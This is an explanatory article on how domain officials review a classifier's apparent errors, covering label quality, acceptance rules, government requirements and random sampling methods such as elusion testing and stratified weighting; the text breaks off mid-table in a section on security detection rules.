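# Expert review of classifier errors by domain officials

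## What is reviewed, by whom and why

Expert review of classifier errors is a check that an institution makes before it relies on a computer program to sort its records. Developers test the program on records that already have an answer and find those where the program's answer differs. An official then reads a few dozen of these records and decides, case by case, whether the program was really wrong. This official, called the reviewing officer, knows the field and is responsible for the work that the program would take over. Cancer registries, eye-screening programmes and the US State Department have all run this kind of review or a similar one. Researchers now do the same with language models (programs that generate text) when they use them to grade other programs' answers.

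### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each item it receives to one of a fixed set of categories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses one to code short descriptions of workplace injuries. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor and fractured an arm. The case needs one code for the occupation (janitor), another for the injury (fracture), and so on. The developers gathered cases that staff had coded in earlier years and used a learning algorithm to find the patterns that link words to codes, rather than writing out rules themselves.

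Many classifiers have two categories, positive and negative. Positive means that a record has the feature the institution is looking for, even if that feature is undesirable. To score such a model, developers set aside test cases that are not used in training. Each test case has an answer, called the reference label, and the score is based on how often the model's output matches that label.

In a hypothetical example, an agency uses a model to mark case records that need a specialist's follow-up. The agency tests the model on 2,000 labelled records, 300 positive and 1,700 negative. Every record falls into one of four groups.

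| | Reference label positive | Reference label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output positive | 255 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) | 315 |
| Model output negative | 45 false negatives (FN) | 1,640 true negatives (TN) | 1,685 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Four measures come out of this two-by-two table.

| Measure | Formula | The agency's model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the model's positives that have a positive label | TP / (TP + FP) | 255 / 315 = 81% |
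| Recall: share of positive labels that the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 255 / 300 = 85% |
| False-positive rate: share of negative labels that the model marks positive | FP / (FP + TN) | 60 / 1,700 = 3.5% |
| False-negative rate: share of positive labels that the model misses | FN / (TP + FN) | 45 / 300 = 15% |

Recall and the false-negative rate always add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is easy to misread as the share of the model's alarms that are false, which is 60 out of 315, or 19%. Precision depends heavily on how common positives are. If only 60 of the 2,000 records were labeled positive, a model with the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 51 true positives and about 68 false positives, and its precision would drop to 43%.

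All four figures depend on the labels as much as on the model. Regulators of medical tests have long faced the same problem, because a new test is often judged against an older method, much as a model is judged against labels. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the word "sensitivity" (the medical name for recall) for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. The calculation is the same when a test is compared with anything weaker, but the FDA asks manufacturers to call the result "positive percent agreement". By that rule, the 85% figure for the agency's model is for now a rate of agreement with the agency's own labels, and whether it can be called recall depends on where those labels came from.

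### Where reference labels come from

Some institutions hire people to write the labels. In *Detecting substance-related problems in narrative investigation summaries of child abuse and neglect*, Perron, Victor and colleagues (2019) had four social-work students read summaries from a state child welfare agency and note whether the caseworker had described a problem with drugs or alcohol. The students agreed closely. On the 91 summaries that all four read, their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. The team also dropped 138 of the 3,094 summaries as too ambiguous to label, which presumably made the test easier than classifying the agency's real files. The paper's accuracy figures still depend on labels that the team "necessarily assumed to be correct".

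They did not use the substance-abuse field on the agency's existing risk-assessment form because a state audit had found improper risk assignments in 37% of cases. Administrative fields like this one can be very poor labels, though they are tempting because they already exist. *An external validation of coding for childhood maltreatment* compared codes in routine health records with clinical assessments and found that the codes missed 254 of 553 clinically confirmed cases. Scoring a model against those codes would count a false positive each time the model correctly flagged one of the missed cases. In *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, a study of a rare bone-marrow cancer, physicians reviewed patients whom every model had flagged in apparent error and found five with a confirmed diagnosis but no diagnosis code in the record.

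Past official decisions are another source. The US State Department trained a model on its reviewers' earlier rulings on whether to declassify diplomatic cables from 1995 to 1997, according to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Such rulings carry authority, but officials make mistakes and contradict one another, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) points out that inconsistent data limits how accurate this type of model can be. To measure errors in routine decisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had experts recode 1,000 random injury cases without seeing the original codes, and national-office staff settled their disagreements (Measure, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, 2017). Judged against the experts' final codes, the original occupation codes were right 68.3% of the time, even though they had already passed through several rounds of checks.

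The Kentucky Cancer Registry's classifier sorts pathology reports into those that describe a cancer or other condition the registry must record ("reportable") and those that do not. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (Hands, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 418,166 reports. For about half of them, the label came from a single specialist who sorted reports quickly and tended to keep anything that might be cancer. For the rest, it came from an older model trained on reports from Seattle, and no human had checked its non-reportable labels. When registry staff later re-read 600 reports in full, they reversed 62 of 300 reportable labels and only 1 of 300 non-reportable ones. One would expect this imbalance from a hurried reader whose priority was not to miss a cancer.

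### Apparent errors and real ones

A disagreement between the model and the reference label is an apparent error until someone checks which is right. An apparent false positive is a case that the model marked positive and the label marks negative, and an apparent false negative is the reverse. If the model and label agree, the record is an agreement case.

In Kentucky, the classifier had 478 apparent false negatives. Hands and colleagues read 30 of them, drawn at random, and found nothing reportable in 26. Several of these contained phrases such as "Negative for malignant cells". They also read 30 of the 25,448 apparent false positives, ten from each of three parts of the test set, and 9 contained clearly reportable findings, including an invasive carcinoma. They call this reading "not rigorous", but it is consistent with what the registry staff found in their 600 reports.

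Other reviews have produced very different proportions. Two concern screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, adjudicators overturned 560 of the 880 positive labels that the model had contradicted, but only 140 of the 2,710 negative ones. Most of the apparent false negatives were therefore labeling errors, while nearly all of the apparent false positives were model errors. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the labels came from general practitioners, and an ophthalmologist agreed with the model on 306 of 328 apparent false positives. The developers had picked borderline cases for that review, so the 93% does not describe their false positives in general. An agency can't borrow a figure from another review because it depends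 too much on who made the labels and which disagreements the reviewers chose to read.

Haste and missing codes explain only some of these faulty labels. Others correctly answer a slightly different question. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language models as graders of other models' answers. The reference label recorded whether an answer had adopted a particular false claim that the experimenters induced, but the graders could flag any statement that conflicted with the source documents. The researchers read 25 apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. Of the 25, 22 contained some other genuine error, 2 had a mistaken label and 1 was unclear. Programming benchmarks, which use automatic tests as the answer key, can fail in a similar way. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of tasks that models often failed, in which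 at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

Some records have no clear correct code. Measure mentions an injured worker whose job title was "firefighter/paramedic", in a coding system with separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. When experts independently coded the same injury cases, pairs of them agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. For ambiguous records like the firefighter/paramedic's, it may not be very useful to ask whether the model or the label is wrong.

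Labels can be wrong even when the classifier agrees with them. The classifier had reproduced 61 of the 62 reportable labels that the Kentucky staff reversed, which is unsurprising because it learned from labels of much the same origin. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found similar hidden errors in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Experts reviewed random images whose labels an automatic error-finder had not flagged and judged 16% of the labels faulty, more than half of them because the image fitted more than one label.

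### The usual review and its purposes

The usual procedure is an error review, which samples only apparent false positives and apparent false negatives. A person with knowledge of the field reads a few dozen randomly chosen records and decides whether the classifier was right about each one. In a typical example, from *A natural language processing and deep learning approach to identify child abuse*, an expert physician assessed 25 randomly chosen misclassified cases, 6 false negatives and 19 false positives. The reviewers are not always officials. In the Kentucky study, the researchers read the 60 disputed reports themselves, while registry staff separately re-read 600.

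An institution wants this review partly to check its labels. If many of the apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, the published scores may understate the model's accuracy, and the institution also learns of faults in its own files. Officials do use this point to defend models. In October 2023, Federal News Network reported that Eric Stein, a State Department official, said the declassification model was 97% as accurate as humans, and that some of the remaining 3% "weren't even review decisions" but data-quality problems and the like.

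Institutions also want to know how the model fails, which they can't learn from a percentage. The physician in the child-abuse study noticed that all 6 false negatives were babies under seven months with very sparse medical records. In some of the false positives, the deciding information had reached the hospital's child-protection team only later, so the model never had it. A better algorithm would not have prevented those errors. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer checked a language model that sorted child-welfare narratives by type of drug. Precision was 92% or better for five categories and 35% for inhalants. Reading the errors showed why. The model had marked one narrative as inhalant use because it mentioned tubes "for inhaling or snorting drugs", but the drugs were cocaine and heroin.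 In another, "acid" meant a solvent for crack cocaine, but the model had put the case under hallucinogens. The researchers excluded both categories from further use.

The last purpose of the review is to get an official's assent to the model. Somebody has to answer for the decision to use it, and a director will find it easier to approve if a respected official has read the mistakes and finds them acceptable. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Teixeira and Boyas, 2017), a guide for US administrators, sets a similar formal requirement, that a model's results should not conflict with the intuition of subject experts. The guide rightly lists this separately from the requirement that false positives and false negatives stay within limits fixed in advance, since an expert may feel comfortable with a model whose error rates are too high, or uneasy about one whose rates are acceptable.

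Officials can also misjudge the cases they review. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes how State Department reviewers checked samples of the declassification model's decisions, including ones that nobody had reason to doubt. In one check of 405 cables that the model had marked as exempt from release, the reviewers agreed with it only 58.1% of the time, against an expected 85%. Agreement was low because the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance.

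The invented agency holds an ordinary error review. Its reviewing officer reads random samples of 20 of the 60 apparent false positives and 20 of the 45 apparent false negatives. The officer finds that 8 of the sampled false positives are real positives and 6 of the sampled false negatives are real negatives, and agrees with the reference label in the other 26 cases.

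## Setting the question and the acceptance rule before any case is read

A records manager might tell the agency's director that the labels are unreliable, since the officer overturned 14 of the 40 in dispute. The project team might say that the model's mistakes are ones a sensible colleague could make, that the model is more accurate than its scores indicate, or that it is ready for use. These claims answer four different questions, and 40 disputed records are much better evidence on some of them than on others.

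### Four questions in one review

To check whether the agency's reference labels are right, someone has to re-read a random sample of all the labelled records, preferably without seeing the label or the model's output. An error review covers only the records where the model and the label disagree, which were 105 of the 2,000 in the agency's test. It can show that many of those labels are wrong, but it can't detect a wrong label that the model has reproduced. In Kentucky, the model had reproduced nearly all the faulty "reportable" labels.

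An error review is well suited to showing whether the model's mistakes are understandable. The officer reads each record as the model received it and looks for what caused the error. Twenty cases are often enough to reveal a common cause. But an understandable mistake can do as much harm as a baffling one, as when a model overlooked abused babies whose medical records were nearly empty.

To find out how often the model errs, the agency needs a random sample of the kind of records the model will classify in use, with answers it can trust. An error review starts from the records where the model's output differs from the label. The officer can strike records off that list but can't add any from the 1,895 cases where the two match.

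Whether a classifier is fit for a stated use depends on its error rates, the consequences of each error, what staff do with the output, and how well the present method works. People often forget to consider the present method. Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics got almost a third of occupation codes wrong, so a model that was right 75% of the time would be an improvement there. An error review helps with this judgment mainly by showing how serious the individual mistakes are.

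A model can follow its instructions well and still not achieve their purpose. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with names, race and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to remove this information. They asked separately whether the tool met the state's requirements and whether those requirements hide a person's race. The tool complied on 96.7% of narratives, but other details, such as locations, still helped to predict the arrested person's race. Removing those details as well eliminated 43.1% of the predictive signal that remained after compliance. A prosecutor who checked the tool's work only against the state's list would have missed this.

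### What an acceptance rule has to settle

An acceptance rule states, before the review, which results are good enough for the model to pass. Suppose the agency will tolerate a model that misses up to 10% of the records that need follow-up, and its model misses 15% according to the labels. The model can pass only if the officer decides that enough of the apparent false negatives were never positive, and some of those records will be borderline. An officer who knows the limit, likes the project and has no written definition to apply could decide enough borderline cases in the model's favour for it to pass, even if each judgement is honest.

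The acceptance rule should start with how the agency will use the output, because the use determines how much an error matters. Teixeira and Boyas make the acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives depend on the consequences of each. Suppose the agency only wants to know how many records statewide need follow-up. In the test, the model marked 315 records positive, while 300 were labeled positive. The 60 false positives and 45 false negatives largely cancel out, so the total is only 5% too high. That may be good enough for deciding how many specialists to hire. But if the agency uses the same output to choose which families a specialist contacts, the errors don't cancel out, because calling 60 families who don't need it doesn't help the 45 who are missed.

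Counts can mislead too. In a county where 3% of records are positive, rather than 15%, a classifier with the same error rates would label about 119 of 2,000 records positive when the true number is 60, so the county would appear to have twice its actual need. A rule for counts should therefore limit the error in each county and yearly total the agency plans to compare, while a rule for decisions about people has to limit the individual errors.

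The choice of unit also affects the error rate. Walia and colleagues failed a whole narrative if the tool left in a single name, even in 10,000 words, and by that standard 3.3% of narratives failed. Counting each name separately would have given a far lower rate for the same output. The definition of the category matters just as much, since the failure rate rose to 6.7% when they also counted locations left in the text. Prosecutors' offices that used the tool in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.698% of reports, presumably because staff flagged only the lapses they noticed.

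For a case record, the fairest unit is the text as it was on the day of sorting, since the model can't use what arrives later. The agency must decide in advance whether the definition covers a need the family had last year, one the caseworker only suspects, or one a specialist is already handling. It must also decide how to count records that remain unclear under any definition, such as the record of the injured firefighter/paramedic.

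Severity grades separate errors that a simple error rate counts together. The UK government's guidance on testing AI, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), suggests grading defects this way and gives the example of 5 critical issues that the team must fix and 12 minor ones. If the team can't fix an ethical or safety problem, the project's governing body has to accept it explicitly. For a classifier, the grade should depend on what happens to the person if nobody notices the error, rather than on how foolish the error looks, because an absurd misreading may concern something trivial.

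### A rule for the invented agency

Suppose the agency receives 20,000 records a year, ten times as many as in its test. A false positive takes up half an hour of a specialist's time. The agency estimates that a false negative delays help by three months and adds ten hours of later work, apart from the harm to the family. At the test's error rates, there would be 600 false positives a year, taking up 300 hours, and 450 false negatives, adding 4,500 hours.

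If *p* is the chance that a record is a real positive, marking it for a specialist saves 10*p* hours on average and wastes 0.5(1 − *p*). The saving is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5/10.5, or about 5%, so if only hours mattered, the agency should mark even records that are very probably negative. But its specialists have time to read only 4,000 records a year, and they may start to skim if most of what they receive is irrelevant. The agency therefore needs a separate limit on false positives.

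| Element | The agency's rule |
|---|---|
| Use | The model selects records for a specialist to read. Staff do not check the rest. The agency does not use the output to refuse a service or open an investigation. |
| Unit | One case record, with the text it contained on the day of sorting |
| Positive category | The record describes a current or suspected need that the agency's manual assigns to a specialist, and no specialist is dealing with it yet. Past needs do not count. |
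| Failure | The model's category differs from the one the officer reaches under this definition, however understandable the mistake. |
| Unclear records | They count as failures. If they make up more than 10% of the sample, the agency rewrites the definition and repeats the review. |
| Severity of a miss | Critical: someone could suffer serious injury or lose their home during the delay. Serious: the need will probably get worse before the next routine contact. Minor: routine contact will come in time. |
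| Limit on false negatives | The model misses at most 10% of real positives, and the sample contains no critical miss. |
| Limit on false positives | At most 30% of the records that the model marks are false positives, and it marks at most 4,000 records a year. |
| After a fail | Staff go on sorting by hand. The developers may change the model and return for a new review with new cases. Only the director may waive a limit, in writing and with reasons. |

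The 10% limit applies to all real positives, including any that both the model and the label missed, so the officer's 40 disputed records can't show whether the model meets it. The agency needs a four-group sample, which takes random cases from all four combinations of model output and reference label. The condition on critical misses is a zero-failure plan, meaning the agency rejects the model if the sample contains even one. A small sample with no critical misses is weak evidence, so the agency must also fix the number of cases in advance.

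If a model fails, the remedy depends on which limit it broke. Many classifiers give each record a score and mark it positive above a cut-off, which developers can lower. With a lower cut-off, the agency's model might find 276 of the 300 positives, missing 8%, and produce 114 false positives, or 29% of the 390 records it marked. Over a year it would mark 3,900 records, and its errors would use up 2,970 hours instead of 4,800. At least when judged against the labels, it would be within the limits on rates and workload.

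If the critical misses all came from one kind of record, such as very short ones, staff could read records of that kind by hand and the agency could write a narrower rule for the rest. Either way, the officer needs new cases, because developers who have seen the old ones can tune the model to pass them.

For statewide counts, the agency could drop the severity grades and the workload limit. It might instead require each county's yearly total to be within 5% of the true number. This model could easily fail that test in counties with few positives.

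### Who should judge the cases

The officer has to know both the field and the written definition. The State Department reviewers who misread the declassification guidance did declassification work as part of their job. The officer also needs to be senior enough for others to take a bad result seriously, since a project manager can easily talk a junior specialist out of one.

It is hard to find one person with both authority and independence. The head of the programme that will use the model has the authority, but may also have promised that it would save money. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* treats past or present involvement in a system's design as a possible conflict of interest. It recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department, and warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems may appear biased.

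One solution is to have different people judge the cases and sign. In the invented agency, the director could sign and the head of the specialist unit could judge the cases, provided that he or she had no part in the project. The unit head would still not be neutral, because the unit's staff lose half an hour to every false positive but never see missed records.

Developers should test their own work too, because people who know a system well are good at finding and repairing its faults. That doesn't make them the right people to decide whether it passes. Walia and colleagues built the redaction tool they tested, and the errors they found helped them cut its failure rate by nearly 80%.

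It is less obvious whether the officer should be the person who wrote the category definition. The author knows what the definition was meant to cover and can settle cases that nobody foresaw. But authors tend to judge by what they meant and may not notice where the text differs. If the author also trained the people who labelled the test cases, the author's agreement with them may only mean that they share unwritten assumptions. An agency with no other expert can still use the author, as long as a second person who has only the written text judges some of the same records.

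### What governments require before use

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their access to government services. Whether the rules cover a classifier therefore depends on how an agency uses it. An agency that relied on a model to decide which families receive a service would probably have to comply, while one that only used it to count cases probably would not.

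For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If they can't see inside a vendor's model, they must test it another way, such as by querying it and examining the outputs. They must also write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who took no part in development review it. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. OMB wants this official to be someone who answers for the programme's results.

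OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. Agencies must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum exempts small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified, and allows that officer to waive individual requirements in writing. It does not apply to intelligence agencies. OMB lets each agency choose its own error limits and number of test cases.

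Canada places the responsibility on the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients and ranks them by impact from level 1 to level 4. Outside experts must review any system at level 2 or above, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. Level 4 requires at least two experts. Under the April 2023 text, a level 3 system also needed approval from the department's Deputy Head, and a level 4 system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments of June 24, 2025 strengthened senior-level accountability and improved testing and monitoring.

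In the Canadian expert review, reviewers examine the impact assessment and supporting documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a system could pass without any official having read one of its mistakes. The Government of Canada asks for reviewers with technical and ethical expertise, normally with at least five years' experience. They divide their findings into major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, and minor ones. The Assistant Deputy Minister receives the report together with the department's response.

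The UK has guidance rather than a binding rule. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post on the blog of the government's Central Digital and Data Office, announced Boban's framework in September. Of the three countries' documents, Boban's comes closest to calling for an acceptance rule. It tells teams to write down target values at the planning stage, such as the required precision and recall or the highest acceptable error rate, and to test against them later. The testers then recommend that the department proceed, proceed with conditions or rework the system. Senior officials and governance boards decide and record the approval.

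California's rules for its prosecutors are much vaguer. The state requires offices to validate any automated redaction tool, but Walia and colleagues found that it only suggested checking accuracy on "a representative set of documents" and monitoring performance over time. One office could fail a report for a single missed name while another passed one with several, and both could say they had validated the tool.

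### A classifier built to officials' criteria

In one recent case, officials supplied the criteria before the classifier existed. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, to build a classifier that would flag conversations that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. They wanted it to leave harmless conversations about energy, medicine or policy unflagged. Axios reported the result on August 21, 2025, in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

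According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared outside the classified system, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. They could not test it on real material because NNSA had to keep secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' privacy. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the cycle.

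The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and 80 harmless ones. Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100 would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were concerning, such a classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

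NNSA was one of the few organizations that could say what a dangerous question looks like. But it both wrote the warning signs and confirmed the labels, so the test measured how closely the classifier followed NNSA's view of the danger. The test could not reveal kinds of dangerous questions that NNSA had left off its list. Anthropic also does not report any limits the two sides set beforehand, or say whether the final figures came from prompts it had not used in earlier rounds.

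Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations with Claude. It reported that the system performed well and caught test queries from colleagues who didn't know it was running, but gave no error rates. The classifier produced false positives when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging people who were only discussing those events. A second tool that summarised several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. Anthropic explained that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to reproduce in artificial prompts.

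## Drawing the cases

The agency's officer read 20 of the 60 apparent false positives. Those 20 can represent the other 40 only if they were drawn at random. Drawing cases is clerical work that takes perhaps an afternoon, but careful reading afterwards can't correct a badly drawn sample.

### The draw, step by step

The agency first defines the population, the whole set of records that the result will describe. In the agency's test, this is the 2,000 labelled records. In a trial on new work, it might be every record that three offices receive between March and May. The agency excludes records used to train the model and decides beforehand how to treat duplicates. If it also leaves out records that are hard to classify, the result will not apply to them. The model must also stay fixed during the test. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for software that sorts legal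 documents, describes a test in which the user sets the cut-off beforehand and the software stops updating the model until the test is over.

The developers then run the model on the whole population and list the cases in each of the four groups. Every record should be on exactly one list, and each list should be sorted by record number.

Next, a computer shuffles each list and takes as many cases as the plan requires from the top. If the plan allows for more cases later, the next ones on the shuffled list are still a random choice. The computer's random-number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same shuffle. Anyone who has the original list, the software and the seed can repeat the draw to check it.

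US Medicare auditors follow rules of this kind when they review a sample of a provider's claims. They use the sample to estimate how much the provider owes on all of its claims, so the provider has good reason to challenge the sample. According to ICD10monitor's *Statistical Extrapolation in Medicare Audits*, every claim must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Auditors must also keep the full list of claims and record the software, the seed and the order of selection. The official instructions are in CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019).

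A team that records its seed can still try a dozen seeds and keep the sample it likes best. The agency's director could prevent this by choosing the seed before the developers make the lists.

Finally, the agency keeps every case it has drawn. Reviewers will be tempted to replace an illegible or nearly empty record with the next one on the list, but the model may well fail most often on such records, as it did in the child-abuse study. The agency's acceptance rule therefore counts unclear records as failures. Relativity's software likewise counts any document a reviewer skips as relevant when it calculates how many relevant documents the model missed.

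### What happens when someone picks the cases

Suppose 24 of the agency's 60 apparent false positives are real positives with a wrong label, the same 40% that the officer found in the sample. The model gives each record a score between 0 and 1, and 15 of the 60 score above 0.9. A label is more likely to be wrong when the model gives a very high score to a record labelled negative, so suppose 12 of these 15 are real positives. If a team showed the officer ten of the 15, the officer would probably find that about eight were real positives, and the team might announce that 80% of the model's apparent false positives were labelling mistakes. If the team picked from the other 45, the figure would be about 27%.

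Reviewing the highest-scoring cases is an efficient way to find labels that need repair, but developers should leave these cases out of the count unless the random draw also selected them.

A request for "typical" errors gives the officer mostly clear cases that are easy to judge, because few people would choose a muddled, contradictory file as typical. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test looks more accurate than it is when the patients in the study are all obviously ill or obviously well.

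*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews research on American police officers who specialise in recognising drug use. These officers question and examine a driver, then give an opinion on whether a drug has impaired the driver and, if so, what type. Prosecutors cite the three studies as evidence that the method works. In one of them, a laboratory study, officers were worse at recognising the lower dose of every drug tested at more than one dose. The study's headline accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

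### Looking for false negatives

A labelled test set supplies apparent false negatives directly, and the agency's developers already have their list of 45.

Records have no labels in live use. Specialists still find false positives, because they open every record the model flags and soon see that some need no follow-up. Nobody opens the other records, so only a few false negatives surface, when somebody happens to notice them through complaints or accidents. To estimate the total number of false negatives, the agency has to search the records the model did not flag.

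Lawyers face the same task on a larger scale. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, and a company may have millions to search. Many firms use a program that ranks documents by how relevant they appear. People read from the top until relevant documents become rare, and the firm sets the rest aside unread. In an elusion test, the firm draws a random sample from this discard pile, and knowledgeable reviewers count the relevant documents in it. The proportion they find is an estimate of the elusion rate, the share of cases marked negative that are actually positive. Multiplying it by the size of the pile gives the estimated number of missed documents.

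Lawyers used similar checks with keyword searches. EDRM's *Validation of Results*, a guide to searching documents for lawsuits, recommends sampling the documents that no search term matched, and cites a 1985 study in which keyword searches found only 20% of the relevant documents. EDRM also advises sampling documents that an earlier search found but a revised one doesn't. Similarly, whenever its developers change the model, the agency could have someone read a few of the records that the new version no longer marks.

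Suppose the agency tries its model on 20,000 new records. The model marks 3,150 positive and 16,850 negative. The officer reads a random sample of 400 negatives and finds 12 that need a specialist. The estimated elusion rate is 3%, which means about 505 missed records.

An elusion rate of 3% can mean many missed cases when there are many unmarked records. If precision is the same as in the test, the 3,150 marked records include about 2,550 real positives. The model would then have missed 505 of 3,055 positives, or 17%, well above the agency's limit of 10%. Anyone who reports an elusion rate should therefore also report the number of missed cases and compare it with the number found.

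### When people check only the flagged cases

An agency that checks only the cases the model flagged can't measure recall, because it will find no false negatives, however many there are. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises whenever a test's result affects whether anyone checks that result.

Two of the police studies that Kane reviewed have this fault. In the 1986 study of the Los Angeles police, ordinary officers first stopped drivers and arrested those who seemed impaired. A brief examination removed those who showed no sign of drugs. The specialist officers then examined the rest, and the study left out any driver they judged unimpaired. Blood tests found drugs in 162 of the remaining 173 drivers. The specialists had said that all 173 had taken drugs, so they were right 94% of the time.

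The 94% figure reflects how the researchers chose the drivers. Kane points out that a coin toss would have done just as well. It would have labeled about 86.5 of the 173 drivers "drugs", and the label would have been correct for about 81 of them, which is also 94%. The study could not show how many impaired drivers the specialists had let go, or how often they correctly cleared a sober one, because nobody tested the blood of the drivers they let go.

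Partial checking distorts the figures less obviously. Suppose the officer checks all 315 records that the agency's model marked positive in the test and a random fifth of the 1,685 that it marked negative, and agrees with every label. That fifth would contain about 9 of the 45 false negatives and 328 of the 1,640 true negatives. If the project team pooled the checked records, it would calculate a recall of 255/264, or 97%, instead of 85%, and a false-positive rate of 60/388, or 15%, instead of 3.5%. Multiplying the 9 and the 328 by five corrects this, since each of those records represents five.

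Verification bias can also enter a test set before any model exists. An agency might take its labels from specialists' assessments and count every unassessed family as negative. If specialists assessed only the families that staff referred to them, the negatives would include families whose needs nobody had looked into. If a model correctly flagged a need in one of those families, the test would count it as a false positive.

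### Strata and weights

In stratified sampling, the agency divides a group of cases into parts, called strata, and draws at random from each. This helps when a simple random sample would contain too few of the cases that matter. Three ways of dividing are common:

- **By score.** Misses are usually most frequent just below the cut-off, so the agency may want to read more records there.
- **By subgroup.** An overall figure can hide large differences. In the Los Angeles study, the specialists recognised at most 91% of drivers who had taken PCP, but at most 19% of those who had taken cocaine.
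- **By source.** Labels from different places can have different faults, as in the Kentucky test set.

Each stratum then needs a weight, because a case from a large stratum stands for more cases than one from a small stratum. If *N* is the number of cases in a stratum and *r* is the share of its sample that turned out positive, the rate for the whole group is

(*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂ + *N*₃*r*₃ + …) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃ + …)

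Suppose the agency divides its 16,850 negatives by score and the officer reads 100 from each stratum.

| Model's score | Records in stratum | Records read | Real positives found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 850 | 100 | 20 | 170 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 100 | 5 | 200 |
| Low | 12,000 | 100 | 1 | 120 |
| Total | 16,850 | 300 | 26 | 490 |

The weighted elusion rate is 490/16,850, or 2.9%. Without weights, the officer's 26 positives in 300 records would give 8.7%, or about 1,460 misses, roughly three times the weighted estimate. The simple average is too high because a third of the sample came from a stratum that holds only a twentieth of the records.

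The agency could avoid weights by drawing from each stratum in proportion to its size, but then only about 15 of the 300 records would come from just below the cut-off. It can't skip the low stratum, even if those records seem obviously negative, because the single positive found there represents 120 misses, almost a quarter of the total.

The weights are easy to forget when a report gives only one combined figure. Of the Kentucky researchers' 30 cases, ten from each of the three parts of the test set, 9 were reportable. This suggests an overall rate of 30% only if the three parts contributed similar numbers of apparent false positives or had similar rates of reportable cases.

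Dhananjeyan and U (2026) used weights in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, a study of computer-security rules. Security teams write detection rules that raise an alert when activity on a computer matches a suspicious pattern. If a rule causes too many false alarms, staff often add an exception to it. The researchers wrote a program to find edits that narrowed a rule in this way, and it flagged 1,642 of 8,234 edits to a public collection of rules. To test the program, they drew 120 edits, with 60 from those it had flagged and 15 from each of four strata of unflagged edits. One of the researchers judged the shuffled edits without seeing the rule maintainers' explanations.

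| Edits that the program did not flag | Edits in stratum | Edits judged | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added an exception while widening the rule | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Rewrote exceptions with no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Withdrew exceptions | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left exceptions as they were | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

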